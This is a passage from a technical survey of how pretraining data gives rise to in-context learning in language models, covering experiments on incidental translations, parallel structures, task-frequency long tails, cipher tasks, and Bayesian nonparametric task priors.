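Labels such as "French:" or "Traduction:" are much rarer than the translations themselves. Briakou and colleagues found about 4,300 of them, or one for every 7,000 pairs, counting only the most common forms. When PaLM had no examples in its prompt, replacing "French:" with "Français:", and likewise for the other languages, raised the average score for translation out of English from 31.1 to 45.0 on chrF, a measure of character overlap. The score rose mainly because PaLM wrote in the right language 97%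 of the time instead of 69%. With five solved examples in the prompt, the score was 50.3 with either label. These results fit a model that can identify the task from either a label or examples alone.

To find out whether the incidental translations matter, Briakou and colleagues trained smaller versions of PaLM with and without them, putting other bilingual text in their place. These are the BLEU scores for translation into English from French, German, Spanish and Italian:

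| Parameters | Training text | No examples | Five examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | Complete | 12.5 | 14.8 |
| 1 billion | Without translation pairs | 5.1 | 8.9 |
| 8 billion | Complete | 24.0 | 30.4 |
| 8 billion | Without translation pairs | 22.2 | 27.4 |

The 1-billion model lost more than half of its ability to translate without examples, and the 8-billion model lost little. The benefit of examples mostly remained. In the 8-billion model, five examples added 6.4 points before the removal and 5.2 after it. The one clear exception was the 1-billion model translating out of English into the same four languages, where the gain from five examples fell from 15.2 chrF points to 2.3.

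Documents that demonstrate a task help a model perform that task, but a larger model can learn to use examples of translation without having seen many translations. Some of this ability may come from translations that the filter failed to remove from the training data, since it could detect whole sentences but not single words or phrases.

Translations and summaries recur across documents, but it is much harder to estimate how much of the web consists of recurring tasks. Translation is unusually easy to count because a program can recognise the two languages and compare the sentences. Nobody has a comparable detector for tasks in general, and building one would require a list of the tasks to look for.

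### Parallel structures within a document

A page that prints each sentence next to its translation looks a lot like a few-shot prompt. Briakou and colleagues found such pages, but most of the pairs lay in separate paragraphs and followed no fixed format. If models learn from ordinary prose how to use examples, they must learn it from repetition that is less regular than in a few-shot prompt.

In *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) proposed one candidate, the parallel structure, which is a pair of phrases in one context window (the stretch of text a model processes at once) that follow the same template or distribution. Their example is a medical report that mentions "mortality rates again in 2015" and, a sentence later, "Infant mortality in 2013". A model that uses the ending of the earlier phrase has a better chance of predicting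 a year at the end of the later one.

Two phrases are too few for an ordinary statistical test of whether they share a distribution. Chen and colleagues instead checked whether training on the earlier phrase improves the prediction of the later one. Each phrase consists of a context c and a final token x. Starting from a trained model with weights w, they took one step of gradient ascent on the earlier phrase, with step size η:

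w′ = w + η ∇ ln p(x_earlier | c_earlier; w)

The strength of the parallel structure is the resulting change in the log-probability of the later token:

strength = ln p(x_later | c_later; w′) − ln p(x_later | c_later; w)

For a small step, this is close to η times the dot product of the two phrases' gradients. Two phrases count as parallel if training on either one would change the network's weights in a similar direction. The measure uses a model that has already been trained on text, so it can detect similarities of grammar and meaning as well as repeated words.

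Chen and colleagues ran this test with the smallest GPT-2 model on OpenWebText, a public re-creation of WebText. Testing every pair separately would have taken too much computation, so they took each training step on 128 earlier phrases together. The procedure therefore finds a stretch of text that helps predict a later token, but doesn't single out one phrase in it. On a sample of 10,000 windows, the approximate scores correlated with exact ones at 0.71.

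The structures included repeated strings, synonyms, page layouts such as a blank line followed by a year, and facts such as a basketball player's name followed by his position. The two phrases in each structure were 343 tokens apart on average.

They then damaged these structures and measured the effect on in-context learning. In the highest-scoring pairs, they replaced the last token of the later phrase with a random one, at noise levels from 5% to 20%. They continued training four GPT-2 models on the damaged text because training from scratch would have been too expensive. For comparison, they trained the same models on clean text and on text with the same number of random replacements in arbitrary places.

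The test consisted of nine simple tasks, among them changing the tense of a verb, copying a string and recognising palindromes, with 64 to 128 examples in each prompt. Averaged over the four models, damaging parallel structures reduced accuracy (measured as the margin over guessing) by 51%, against 2% for random damage. The scores of the three larger models were as follows:

| Model | Clean text | Random noise | Noise on parallel structures |
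|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 34.8 | 34.9 | 16.7 |
| GPT-2 Large | 38.6 | 42.6 | 24.3 |
| GPT-2 XL | 38.7 | 41.2 | 24.0 |

Relative to clean text, the score fell by 52% for the Medium model, but by 37% and 38% for the two largest. The average drop was 51%, largely because of the smallest model, which must have lost about three quarters of its score. The largest model has only 1.6 billion parameters, so the size of the effect in current models is unknown.

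Two comparisons support the view that damaging parallel structures specifically impaired the models' use of examples in the prompt. After Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the models on 128 examples of each task, those trained on text with damaged parallel structures did about as well as those trained on text with random noise, so they could still perform the tasks. Adding noise to tokens that depended on distant text in other ways reduced accuracy by only 17.5%.

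Repeated strings are also only part of the explanation. Accuracy still fell by 38% when Chen and colleagues left intact all pairs of phrases that ended in the same two tokens. The ability to copy a string fell by 82%, even though the training text still contained its repeated strings. Networks apparently apply what they learn from one kind of parallel structure to others. However, the exclusion was not strict, since two phrases that shared only their last token could still count as parallel.

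A more serious reservation is that continued training on the damaged text in effect teaches the models to stop relying on earlier phrases, because the tokens those phrases would have helped to predict are random. Chen and colleagues intended this, since skipping those tokens would have left the existing ability in place. The experiment shows that a model can unlearn in-context learning from such text, but it is weaker evidence that GPT-2 first acquired the ability from parallel structures. Settling that question would require training a model from scratch.

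Even so, web text clearly contains rules that recur within a document, though each covers less of the text than a task does in the theories. The medical report follows one pattern for dates, another for place names and a third for verbs, all within a few sentences. A Gaussian vector, or a concept in the model of Xie and colleagues, governs its whole sequence.

Chen and colleagues suggest that each type of parallel structure corresponds to a task, and that the diversity of these tasks explains why language models can handle new ones. Their experiments do not test this, because they damaged all types together and never compared a varied corpus with a uniform one. Shin and colleagues (2022) came closer by merging datasets from different domains, which Chen and colleagues report improved in-context learning. *Pelican Soup Framework* (Chiang and Yogatama, 2026) cites the same work for the finding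 that some training corpora do not produce in-context learning at all. However, domains such as news and blogs only roughly approximate tasks, and a merged corpus differs from its parts in more than diversity.

In 2023, Han and colleagues started with in-context examples and searched for pretraining text with similar gradients. They found that this text contains more rare tokens than other text. Their search resembles the detector for parallel structures, which also compares gradients. But Chen and colleagues write that they do not know how rare tokens relate to parallel structures, and a text can contain many rare words without repeating any rule.

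### Word associations in place of tasks

Some theories try to explain in-context learning without assuming that the training text demonstrates tasks. In *From Unstructured Data to In-Context Learning* (2024), Wibisono and Wang used continuous bag of words, a language model that predates the transformer. It predicts a missing word from the average of the other words' vectors in the sentence, ignoring word order. In their simplest setting, each training sentence contains one country and its capital among unrelated filler words. They prove that the trained model can complete a prompt made of country–capital pairs and a new country if the prompt is short enough. With 10 countries, eight-word sentences and a very large stock of filler words, the limit is six pairs.

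The model gives the right capital here because the last country often appeared with that capital in training, not because the pairs in the prompt help. If the prompt contains too many pairs, their influence outweighs that of the last country and the model predicts a filler word. More examples weaken the effect of this stored association, whereas they should improve in-context learning.

A prompt needs examples when a country could be paired with either its capital or its currency. Wibisono and Wang prove that the model favours the relation shown in the prompt if every training sentence contains two pairs of the same relation, because capitals then become associated with other capitals, and currencies with other currencies. They also ran experiments with training sentences that contained at most one pair. When the filler words gave no hint of the relation, the model was right about half the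 time, no better than chance. When some filler words occurred more often with one relation, a large enough model was right every time.

The theory doesn't require attention or word order, but it still requires tasks when the model must choose between relations. Each training sentence in these experiments takes all its pairs from one relation, either capital or currency, so the training data is a mixture of two tasks. The model can identify the task only if the relation recurs within a sentence or if the relation's vocabulary distinguishes it from the other.

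Transformers depend more than the bag-of-words model on how the pairs are arranged in the training text. Wibisono and Wang trained both on artificial sentences in which a country's Olympic code always came directly after the country, while its capital could appear anywhere in the sentence. With five examples in the prompt, the transformer got 99% of the codes and 7% of the capitals right, while the bag-of-words model got 79% and 65%. When the capital always came first in the training sentence and its country last, transformers failed completely on prompts that listed the two side by side. Transformers needed the pairs to appear in training in roughly the same form as in the prompt, not just in the same sentence, which is close to what Chen and colleagues mean by a parallel structure.

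The same holds for abstract patterns. Wibisono and Wang trained transformers on sequences such as a b a c d c, in which each group of three tokens ends as it began. The networks completed new groups almost perfectly, even with irrelevant tokens between the groups. But a single irrelevant token at a random place in the sequence reduced the best version's accuracy from 100% to zero. When the prompt showed a new pattern, a b b c d d e f, the networks continued with e, following the old pattern, instead of f. All their training sequences had followed one rule, so training had never rewarded them for working out which rule applied.

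Wibisono and Wang gave LLaMA 2 six country–capital pairs and a seventh country. The model named the capital 96% of the time when it was also the country's largest city, but only 58% of the time when it was not. In at least three of the six pairs, the capital was not the largest city, so the pairs were good evidence against "largest city" for a predictor choosing between that rule and "capital". Word frequency evidently influences the answer, but the result is also compatible with a model that infers the right task and has learned the smaller capitals less well. Wibisono and Wang say that their theorems do not show that transformers learn in context through co-occurrence.

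An earlier version of their work, *How In-Context Learning Emerges from Training on Unstructured Data*, reports a smaller test. Given three English animal names with their Indonesian translations, both ChatGPT 3.5 and LLaMA 2 translated "elephant" and "tiger" but not "soon" or "main". Wibisono and Wang take this as a sign that the models rely on associated words rather than a general rule for translation. Four words are weak evidence, and a Bayesian predictor could behave the same way if its prior gave more weight to lists of animal names than to translations of arbitrary words.

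### Consistent meanings in place of tasks

The Pelican Soup framework of Chiang and Yogatama takes its name from a game in which players reconstruct a hidden story by asking yes-or-no questions. Once they know the story, they can answer any question about it. In the theory, a reader has to reconstruct what certain words stand for. "She" can refer to anyone, but once a document has used it for a woman who owns a house, the sentence "she has no property" should not follow.

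Chiang and Yogatama assume that people can always tell whether two sentences contradict each other, that no paragraph contains a contradiction, and that a word such as "she" keeps its meaning throughout a document. Under these assumptions, if a few-shot prompt labels positive film reviews "foo" and negative ones "bar", the examples show what the labels mean, and a model that never contradicts its context has to label the next review accordingly.

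Calling this a replacement for tasks would be going too far. The assignment of meanings to words is a hidden variable z with a prior, and once it is fixed it determines which label is right. The bound that Chiang and Yogatama derive for the average loss over T examples is

average loss per label ≤ (1/T) · ln(1/p(z))

Dividing the prior-mass bound on regret by the number of examples gives a bound on the average regret per example. If one document in a million used "foo" and "bar" in the required way, the bound would allow a total loss of up to 13.8 nats. Guessing between two labels gives a loss of 0.69 nats per example, so the bound doesn't guarantee better performance than guessing until the prompt has about 20 examples.

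The framework does offer a better candidate for the task that recurs on the web, which is working out what a word stands for in a particular document. Almost every document gives a temporary meaning to some word, such as a pronoun, a name or an abbreviation, whereas few label film reviews with "foo" and "bar". A network trained on such text could learn to infer temporary meanings in general, including those of labels it has never seen in that role.

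Chiang and Yogatama's assumptions about text are hard to accept as they stand. Web pages contain mistakes, debates and unreliable narrators, but under their theory a single contradiction gives a paragraph zero probability. Pronouns also often change referent within a paragraph, as when "she" refers first to one woman and then to another. Chiang and Yogatama acknowledge that they leave out noise in the training data and assume a perfect language model.

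Chiang and Yogatama tested the idea with GPT-2 Large on four binary classification tasks, using "he" and "she" as labels because pronouns constantly change what they refer to. With 16 examples, the pronoun labels gave accuracies of 56.7% to 65.3%, compared with 51.0% to 63.0% for labels suited to the task and 51.7% to 57.1% for "foo" and "bar". Pronouns gave higher accuracy than "foo" and "bar" on all four tasks, as the theory predicts. But the pronoun prompts also presented each review as a thought that "he" or "she" had, so the advantage may not come from the pronouns alone. They describe the result as a correlation.

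### How independent are the parts of a document?

To obtain their bound, Chiang and Yogatama also assume that the examples are independent of one another once the meanings are fixed. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, make a weaker version of this assumption about the pretraining text itself. They treat the text as a mixture of tasks and prove that a moderate number of examples is enough to identify the right one. For every task and any two successive passages s₁ and s₂, with a line break at the end of s₁, they require

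c₁ ≤ P(s₁) · P(s₂) / P(s₁ s₂) ≤ 1/c₁

where P is the probability under the task and c₁ is a constant between 0 and 1. If c₁ = 1, the passages are exactly independent. The condition applies within each task and not to the mixture as a whole, where an earlier passage still helps to predict a later one by revealing the task.

Each join between two examples can distort the log-likelihood ratio between two tasks by up to 2 ln(1/c₁), so the smaller c₁ is, the more strongly the examples must favour the right task. With c₁ = 1/2, the maximum distortion is 1.4 nats, and examples that favour the right task by more than this on average will still identify it.

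Names alone may make consecutive paragraphs highly dependent, contrary to an assumption that Wies and colleagues consider reasonable. Suppose the task is "biography" and a surname has a one in 100,000 chance of appearing at some point in a paragraph. If the previous paragraph has used that surname, the chance may be one in ten. The two passages together are then 10,000 times likelier than independence would imply, so c₁ can be at most 1/10,000. The possible distortion rises to 18.4 nats per join, far more than the evidence a short example is likely to supply. The theorem would still hold, but its guarantee would be of little use. An actual prompt may have much less distortion than this worst case.

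Narrower tasks would solve the problem by making the parts of a document independent of one another. If the task is "biography of Marie Curie", her name is predictable from the start, and one paragraph reveals less about the next. But far fewer documents share that task than a broader one, and narrowing it further leads back to one task per document.

For some kinds of text, an intermediate level probably satisfies both conditions. Word lists, tables, collections of exercises and pages of questions and answers, unlike stories, arguments and most news reports, consist of many similar items with few links between them. The experiments on real corpora do not establish how much web text is of each kind. Chen and colleagues measured how much one phrase helps to predict another, but not how much of that dependence would remain once the shared rule is known. Some tasks and many small patterns do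 recur in web text, but independence remains an assumption, which is plausible for lists and implausible for connected prose.

Splitting tasks finely adds little to an ideal predictor's loss, since the upper bound on its regret grows only with the logarithm of a task's rarity. It adds more to a real network's loss, because the network has to learn each narrow task from the few documents that contain it.

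## What changes when most tasks are rare?

Word frequencies in English roughly follow a power law, in which the r-th most common word occurs about 1/r times as often as the most common word. If task frequencies in web text follow a similar pattern, a few tasks are very common and most are rare.

Researchers use "long tail" to describe either how often tasks occur or how large their parameters are. A corpus has a long tail of frequencies when it contains many tasks that each occur rarely. In linear regression, a heavy-tailed prior gives more probability than a Gaussian to weight vectors far from zero. A finite list of tasks can have a long tail of frequencies even if no task on it has an extreme parameter.

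### How many examples a rare task needs

Suppose a prompt comes from a rare task t, and a common rival task is the main alternative. After n examples, the log odds in favour of the rival are on average

ln (p(rival) / p(t)) − n·d

where d is the KL divergence per example, the average evidence that one example gives for t over the rival. If the rival is a million times as common, the log odds start at 13.8 nats. With 0.5 nats of evidence per example, which means that a typical example is 1.65 times as likely under t as under the rival, about 28 examples make the odds even. With 0.1 nats per example it takes about 138. Reaching odds of 99 to 1 in favour of t takes another 4.6 nats, or 9 more examples in the one case and 46 in the other.

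A model needs far fewer examples to distinguish two tasks when their rules clearly disagree. If t makes an answer nearly certain and the rival gives it a probability of 1%, that answer supplies 4.6 nats of evidence for t, and three such answers are enough to offset t being a million times rarer. A clear instruction can supply as much evidence in a few words, but no prompt of any length can raise the probability of a task whose prior is zero.

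An ideal predictor loses little when task frequencies follow a power law, because the ceiling on its regret grows only logarithmically as a task becomes rarer. For example, if a million tasks have frequencies proportional to 1/rank, the most common task governs about 7% of documents and the top thousand govern 52%. (Pitman–Yor processes produce similar power laws without a fixed list of tasks.) The ceiling on regret for the rarest task is then 16.5 nats, compared with 13.8 if all tasks were equally common. For the most common task, it falls from 13.8 nats to 2.7. However, in a corpus of a billion documents, a network would have only about 70 from which to learn the rarest task.

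### Rare items favour learning from context

In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) found that a long tail can also make a network more likely to learn from context. They trained a transformer on sequences of eight labelled images of handwritten characters, followed by a ninth image whose label it had to predict. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so the network could store the labels in its weights, which Chan and colleagues call in-weights learning. In "bursty" sequences, the character in the ninth image also appeared three times among the first eight, so the network could instead copy its label from the context.

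The test of in-context learning used two characters that the network had never seen in training, with the labels 0 and 1 assigned at random. To test in-weights learning, the ninth image showed a character that was absent from the first eight. Burstier sequences improved in-context learning and weakened in-weights learning, as did raising the number of characters from 100 to 1,600, and then to 12,800 by rotating and reflecting the images. In-context learning required both burstiness and many characters. It was also stronger when a character could have several labels but kept one of them within a sequence, much as a pronoun keeps its referent for a while.

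In those experiments, all characters were equally common. Chan and colleagues then made the frequency of a character proportional to 1/rank^α, where α is the Zipf exponent. With α = 0, the network learned from context but memorised almost nothing. With strongly skewed frequencies, it memorised the common characters but stopped learning from context. It did both well when α was around 1.

The share of the data taken up by common characters helps to explain this pattern. With 12,800 characters, the ten most common make up 0.1% of the data at α = 0, about 29% at α = 1 and 94% at α = 2. Memorising the labels of those ten is therefore of little use at α = 0 but enough for nearly all the data at α = 2. At α = 1 it helps, but most of the data still consists of other characters, for which copying from the context is easier. The network did not memorise those rarer characters at any exponent.

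Natural languages also have an exponent of about 1, though Chan and colleagues warn that the best value may depend on the training regime. The rare items in the experiment were also characters rather than tasks, since every sequence used the same assignment of labels and only the characters varied. The experiment therefore shows that rare items can lead a network to learn a general rule for using context, but it provides less evidence about how well a network learns a rare rule.

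### The ability can fade

Chan and colleagues stopped training after 500,000 steps. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) used a similar set-up but made every sequence bursty and trained for up to 50 million steps. In-context learning appeared, peaked and then disappeared as in-weights learning slowly replaced it. The training loss fell throughout, even though copying from the context was enough to solve every training sequence.

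More characters slowed the decline, while deeper networks did not consistently help. With a Zipf exponent of 1, in-context learning peaked much later and declined gently. With an exponent of 2, it never appeared. A penalty on large weights seemed to prevent the decline altogether, at least in the training runs Singh and colleagues tried.

These results agree with the account by Wurgaft and colleagues, in which a longer list of things to memorise delays the switch from the general rule to the stored list. It is uncertain how far the results apply to language models, because rare tasks on the web recur far less often than the images in Singh and colleagues' standard dataset. Even with only one sequence per step, each of the 32,000 images was the ninth image more than 1,500 times on average over 50 million steps.

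### Small networks lose the tail

Rare tasks also compete with common ones for room in the network. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) analyse a linear network that learns several regression tasks through one shared layer. Each task has a series of features, and a feature's utility is the frequency of its task multiplied by how much the feature reduces that task's loss. They prove that the best network of width N keeps the N features with the highest utility.

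Suppose two tasks make up 95% and 5% of the data, and each has features worth 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. Multiplied by each task's share of the data, the common task's first four features have utilities of 0.95, 0.24, 0.11 and 0.06, while the rare task's best feature has a utility of 0.05. A network of width 4 therefore learns nothing about the rare task, even with unlimited training data, although it could easily learn that task if trained on it alone.

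In experiments where the rare task appeared only at long intervals, narrow networks learned part of it each time and forgot it as training on common tasks resumed, while wide networks kept what they had learned. Once a wide network has fitted the common tasks, those tasks produce only weak updates to its weights and no longer overwrite what it learned about the rare one.

Huang and colleagues also trained language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on a public text corpus, after inserting invented tasks into it at chosen frequencies. Only the larger models learned the tasks that were both infrequent and complex. The linear theory leaves out task inference, because each task has its own output layer, which in effect identifies the task for the network. But the theory does explain why two models of different sizes trained on the same text can have different effective supports, with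 the smaller model missing tasks that the corpus contains.

### Uncommon ciphers

Shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet, can be used to measure how a task's frequency affects language models. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy, 2024) points out that how often a shift appears on the web does not follow its difficulty. Internet forums use a shift of 13, known as rot-13, to hide spoilers and puzzle solutions, and tutorials often use shifts of 1 and 3, but other shifts are rare.

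McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, estimated that rot-13 is about 60 times as common in web text as rot-2. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 decoded rot-13 far more accurately than rot-2, although the procedure is the same. GPT-4 translated sentences into the usual form of Pig Latin with 42% accuracy and into a rare variant with 23%. It also did better at multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, than at multiplying by 7/5 and adding 31.

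A factor of 60 is only 4.1 nats, and the prompts stated which shift to use, so an ideal predictor would have identified the task immediately. One possible explanation is that language models favor common tasks even when the prompt specifies another. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) models errors this way. It estimates a prior from how often a "key", such as an entity, occurs with each task in the corpus, so a frequent pair can outweigh the evidence in the prompt.

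GPT-4's mistakes on ciphers look different. Given a sentence in rot-12, it answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet" instead of "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning". If it had applied rot-13 by mistake, the output would have been gibberish. It seems to have recognised the task but decoded badly and filled the gaps with plausible English. Its accuracy on rot-13 fell from 51% to 13% when the correct answer was an improbable string of words, which also suggests that it relies on likely text when its decoding is unreliable.

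Training models to reason step by step has removed much of the gap. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, on common and rare versions of five tasks and found similar accuracy on both. Differences reappeared on harder items. When all the words in a list began with "i", the model was better at sorting them into alphabetical order than into reverse order. It also decoded rot-13 better than rot-12 when the answer was improbable text. On acronyms, it scored 100% with first letters and 99.9% with second letters, but used far more tokens on the latter.

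Two papers from 2025 support the same conclusion. In *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, GPT-4o, which lacks such training, decoded ordinary English perfectly with a shift of 3, but its score fell to 0.80 with a shift of 6 and 0.68 with a shift of 9. Larger shifts take more counting, so frequency may account for only part of the decline. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* reports that the reasoning model o4-mini did much better than GPT-4o on Atbash, a rarer cipher that reverses the alphabet. On more complex ciphers, most models still scored near zero.

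*Strategy-Induct* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026) tested all 25 shifts on seven-letter words. With a short task description and a request to reason step by step, Llama 3.1 405B decoded 44% of the words, GPT-4o 80%, and o3-mini, at its highest reasoning setting, 98%. Even if all of o3-mini's errors fell on the 22 uncommon shifts, it would have decoded 98% of those words. But the words were high-probability strings, the easy case in McCoy's experiments. Since o3-mini dates from early 2025, any remaining gap between common and uncommon shifts in the leading models of 2026 probably shows up only on harder material or in the number of tokens used, but there appear to be no published scores by shift for those models.

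Reasoning training may still depend on some earlier exposure. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) trained models with 100 million parameters on artificial arithmetic problems set in different contexts, such as a zoo or a school. It then applied reinforcement learning, which rewards correct solutions, with half of the problems set in a context that had been rare or absent in pretraining. The models carried their skills over to that context if simple problems set in it had made up at least 1% of the pretraining data, but failed if the share was 0.1% or zero. The experiment does not separate the share of the data from the absolute amount. One percent of the 10 billion pretraining tokens is 100 million tokens, and a much rarer task could have as many in a large web corpus.

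### Tasks with extreme parameters

In *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, Azizian and Hasan (2026) measure how heavy the tail of the task distribution is. They use the largest integer q ≥ 2 for which the q-th moment, the average of ‖θ‖^q, is finite, where θ is the vector of task parameters. A smaller q means a heavier tail. Their main example is the Student-t distribution, whose density falls like 1/|θ|^(ν+1) far from zero. It has a very heavy tail at ν = 3, where q is 2, and approaches a Gaussian as ν goes to infinity.

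Heavy tails help when the true task is far from the centre of the prior. If θ* is the true task and T the number of examples, Azizian and Hasan prove that the average distance between the predictions of tasks drawn from the posterior and those of θ* is at most

c · ln(1/π(θ*)) / T + terms of order ln T / T

Here π is the prior density and c depends only on the exact choice of distance. The bound resembles the upper bound on regret, but applies to the posterior after all T examples instead of the total loss over those examples. It holds even when the examples depend on one another.

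For a single weight, the size of ln(1/π(θ*)) under two priors with variance 1 is as follows:

| True weight | Gaussian | Student-t, ν = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 2.9 | 3.7 |
| 3 | 5.4 | 5.1 |
| 5 | 13.4 | 7.0 |
| 10 | 50.9 | 9.7 |

The two priors therefore give different estimates. Suppose the true weight is 10, the noise variance is 0.25, and the only example is x = 1, y = 10. The Gaussian prior pulls the estimate down to 8.0, while the Student-t prior gives 9.9. If the true weight is instead 1 and the example is x = 1, y = 1, the Gaussian prior does better, giving 0.80 while the Student-t prior gives 0.64.

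The cost of heavy tails appears when training includes only a limited number of tasks. Azizian and Hasan bound the generalization error, which is the gap between a model's expected loss on new tasks and its loss on the training sequences. With N training tasks and one sequence of length T for each, the error exceeds the following bound with probability at most δ, when δ is small:

C · L · √T · (1 + A√T + B·T) / (δ^(1/q) · √N)

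L measures how strongly the model's predictions react to a change in one input, A how strongly the task affects the data, and B how strongly earlier data affect later data. C collects the remaining factors, some of which also depend on q. For δ = 0.001 and 1,000 tasks, the term 1/δ^(1/q) is 32 when q = 2 and 2.2 when q = 9, which is the value of q for a Student-t prior with ν = 10. For larger δ, a logarithmic term replaces this power and the tail matters less.

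Dependence between examples raises the number of tasks needed. If the examples are independent given the task, B is zero, and with L and A constant, doubling the context length requires four times as many tasks to keep the bound the same. If B is a positive constant, doubling the context length requires eight times as many.

Azizian and Hasan conclude that heavy-tailed priors make it easier to identify unusual tasks but harder to generalise from few training tasks. Both theorems give upper bounds, and comparing upper bounds does not prove that the actual errors follow the same order, so the evidence for the trade-off is largely experimental.

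In these experiments, transformers were trained on linear regression with Student-t priors of equal variance and tested on tasks centred at increasing distances from zero. When every training sequence had a new task, the Gaussian prior was best for small shifts and the heavy-tailed priors were best for large ones. With few training tasks, this advantage of heavy tails disappeared. Heavy tails also helped with large shifts when the task was to predict an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, a quantity that fluctuates randomly but drifts back towards an average. The hidden parameters were the average and the speed of return.

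One experiment tested the effect of dependence using stochastic Volterra equations, in which a process's whole past influences its next value. Reducing the number of training tasks from 5,000 to 500 tripled the error when the influence of the past was strong but barely changed it when the influence was weak.

Azizian and Hasan did not test their theory on text, and some of its assumptions are hard to apply there. The task-selection theorem describes the Bayes-optimal predictor, which transformers do not always match. The generalization bound treats tasks as points in space and assumes that nearby points produce similar sequences. It is unclear how far apart translation and summarising would be, or which would be more extreme.

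The moment condition also doesn't depend on whether task frequencies have a long tail. On any finite list of tasks, ‖θ‖ has a maximum, so every moment is finite, whether the tasks are equally common or their frequencies follow a power law. Azizian and Hasan nevertheless suggest that a long-tailed mixture of tasks in text would improve in-context learning but hurt generalization, and they cite the character experiments of Chan, Singh and their colleagues as consistent with this trade-off. In those experiments, in-context learning disappeared at high Zipf exponents, where the rare characters have the least total probability and the tail is therefore lightest. This is consistent with a long tail helping in-context learning, but it isn't evidence that a long tail hurts generalization.

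## Can nonparametric and hierarchical priors describe the tasks in language?

A finite list of tasks excludes every task not on it, and someone has to choose its length in advance. Nonparametric priors avoid both problems by letting the number of tasks grow with the number of documents. According to *Bayesian Nonparametrics* (Moraffah, 2024), their main attraction is that they adapt to the complexity of the data without anyone specifying that complexity by hand.

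### The seating rule

The standard example is the Dirichlet process. Statisticians explain it with a restaurant that has infinitely many tables, where each customer stands for a document and each table for a task. After n customers have sat down, the next one joins a table of c customers with probability c/(n + α) and opens a new table with probability α/(n + α). A larger α, called the concentration, produces more tasks. Each new table receives a random task from a base distribution, such as the Gaussian over regression vectors. With that base, tasks recur as they do on a finite list, but new Gaussian vectors keep appearing.

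The Pitman–Yor process adds a discount d between 0 and 1. It subtracts d from the count at every occupied table and adds the total to the chance of a new one. With K occupied tables, the probabilities become

occupied table: (c − d) / (n + α)

new table: (α + d·K) / (n + α)

Suppose the concentration is 1 and the first ten documents were seven translations and three summaries. Under the Dirichlet process, the next document is a translation with probability 64%, a summary with probability 27% and a new task with probability 9%. With a discount of 0.5, these probabilities become 59%, 23% and 18%.

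The gap widens as documents accumulate. Under the Dirichlet process, the chance of a new task falls like 1/n regardless of how many tasks have appeared. Under the Pitman–Yor process, every new task makes further new tasks more likely. With concentration 1, the two processes give these values after a million documents:

| | Dirichlet process | Pitman–Yor, discount 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of distinct tasks | 14 | 2,255 |
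| Expected number of tasks seen only once | 1 | 1,128 |
| Chance that the next document has a new task | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 886 |

The 14 is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n for n = 1,000,000, and this sum grows like the logarithm of n. The 2,255 is about 2.26·√n − 2.

Word counts look much more like the right-hand column. Vocabulary grows roughly as a power of corpus length, and often around half of the distinct words in a corpus occur only once. A discount of 0.5 reproduces these features but makes frequencies fall too steeply, like 1/rank². English word frequencies follow a 1/rank law, which needs a discount close to 1. The networks of Chan and colleagues both memorised and learned from context at this same 1/rank setting. Even with a discount of 0.8, a million draws would produce about 85,000 distinct tasks.

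The choice of process affects how many examples an ideal predictor needs to infer that a prompt contains a new task. After a million training documents, the log prior odds against a new task are 13.8 nats under the Dirichlet process and 6.8 under the Pitman–Yor process. If each example provides 0.5 nats of evidence, overcoming these odds takes 28 examples under the Dirichlet process and 14 under Pitman–Yor, not counting the examples needed to identify the new task. It isn't known whether tasks on the web follow the same law as words.

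### Contexts that share a parent

The seating rule sets how often tasks recur, but each new task is independent of the old ones. Related tasks call for a hierarchical prior, in which several unknown distributions share an unknown parent.

Researchers first used such priors on language to deal with rare contexts. An n-gram model predicts the next word from the last few words, and most sequences of three or four words are too rare for reliable counts. As Feder and Urbanke (2026) recount in *Learning Source Structure*, MacKay and Peto (1995) coupled the contexts through a hierarchical Dirichlet model. The Dirichlet distribution is a distribution over lists of probabilities, and its parameters act like counts from earlier data. If the parent distribution is known and η is the strength of the coupling, the forecast after N observations of a context is

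P(word | context) = (count of the word + η · its probability under the parent) / (N + η)

Suppose a document has used "near San" twice, both times followed by "Diego". The parent is the distribution after "San" alone, which gives "Francisco" a probability of 0.4 and "Diego" 0.2. With η = 5, the forecast after "near San" is 0.29 for "Francisco" and 0.43 for "Diego", whereas raw counts would give 0 and 1. In practice the parent is unknown too, and every context that ends in "San" helps to estimate it.

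Yee Whye Teh (2006) replaced the Dirichlet distributions with Pitman–Yor processes. Contexts still share information, and the word frequencies now follow a power law.

These are priors over word sequences. Each describes a language with a single set of next-word probabilities. Once these probabilities are known from a large corpus, a new document adds almost no information about them, so the whole corpus in effect has only one task.

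A task prior built from such a model must draw a set of probabilities for each document, and some documents must share a set so that tasks recur. The seating rule allows this if it assigns a whole set of probabilities to each table. The hardest addition is a richer definition of a task. A list of which word follows each pair of words cannot express "translate into French", because that rule also applies to words that have not yet appeared in the document. Grammars, which build sequences from nested parts, are one candidate for richer rules.

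### Induction heads as smoothed counts

*Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (D'Angelo, Yüksel et al., 2026) made the first of these additions. In its experiments, a task is a table of next-token probabilities, and every training sequence has a new one. There are five possible tokens, and each token depends on the two before it, so a table covers 25 contexts. These contexts have unrelated probabilities under an independent prior. A hierarchical prior instead gives contexts that end in the same token a shared parent distribution, and these parent distributions share a parent too.

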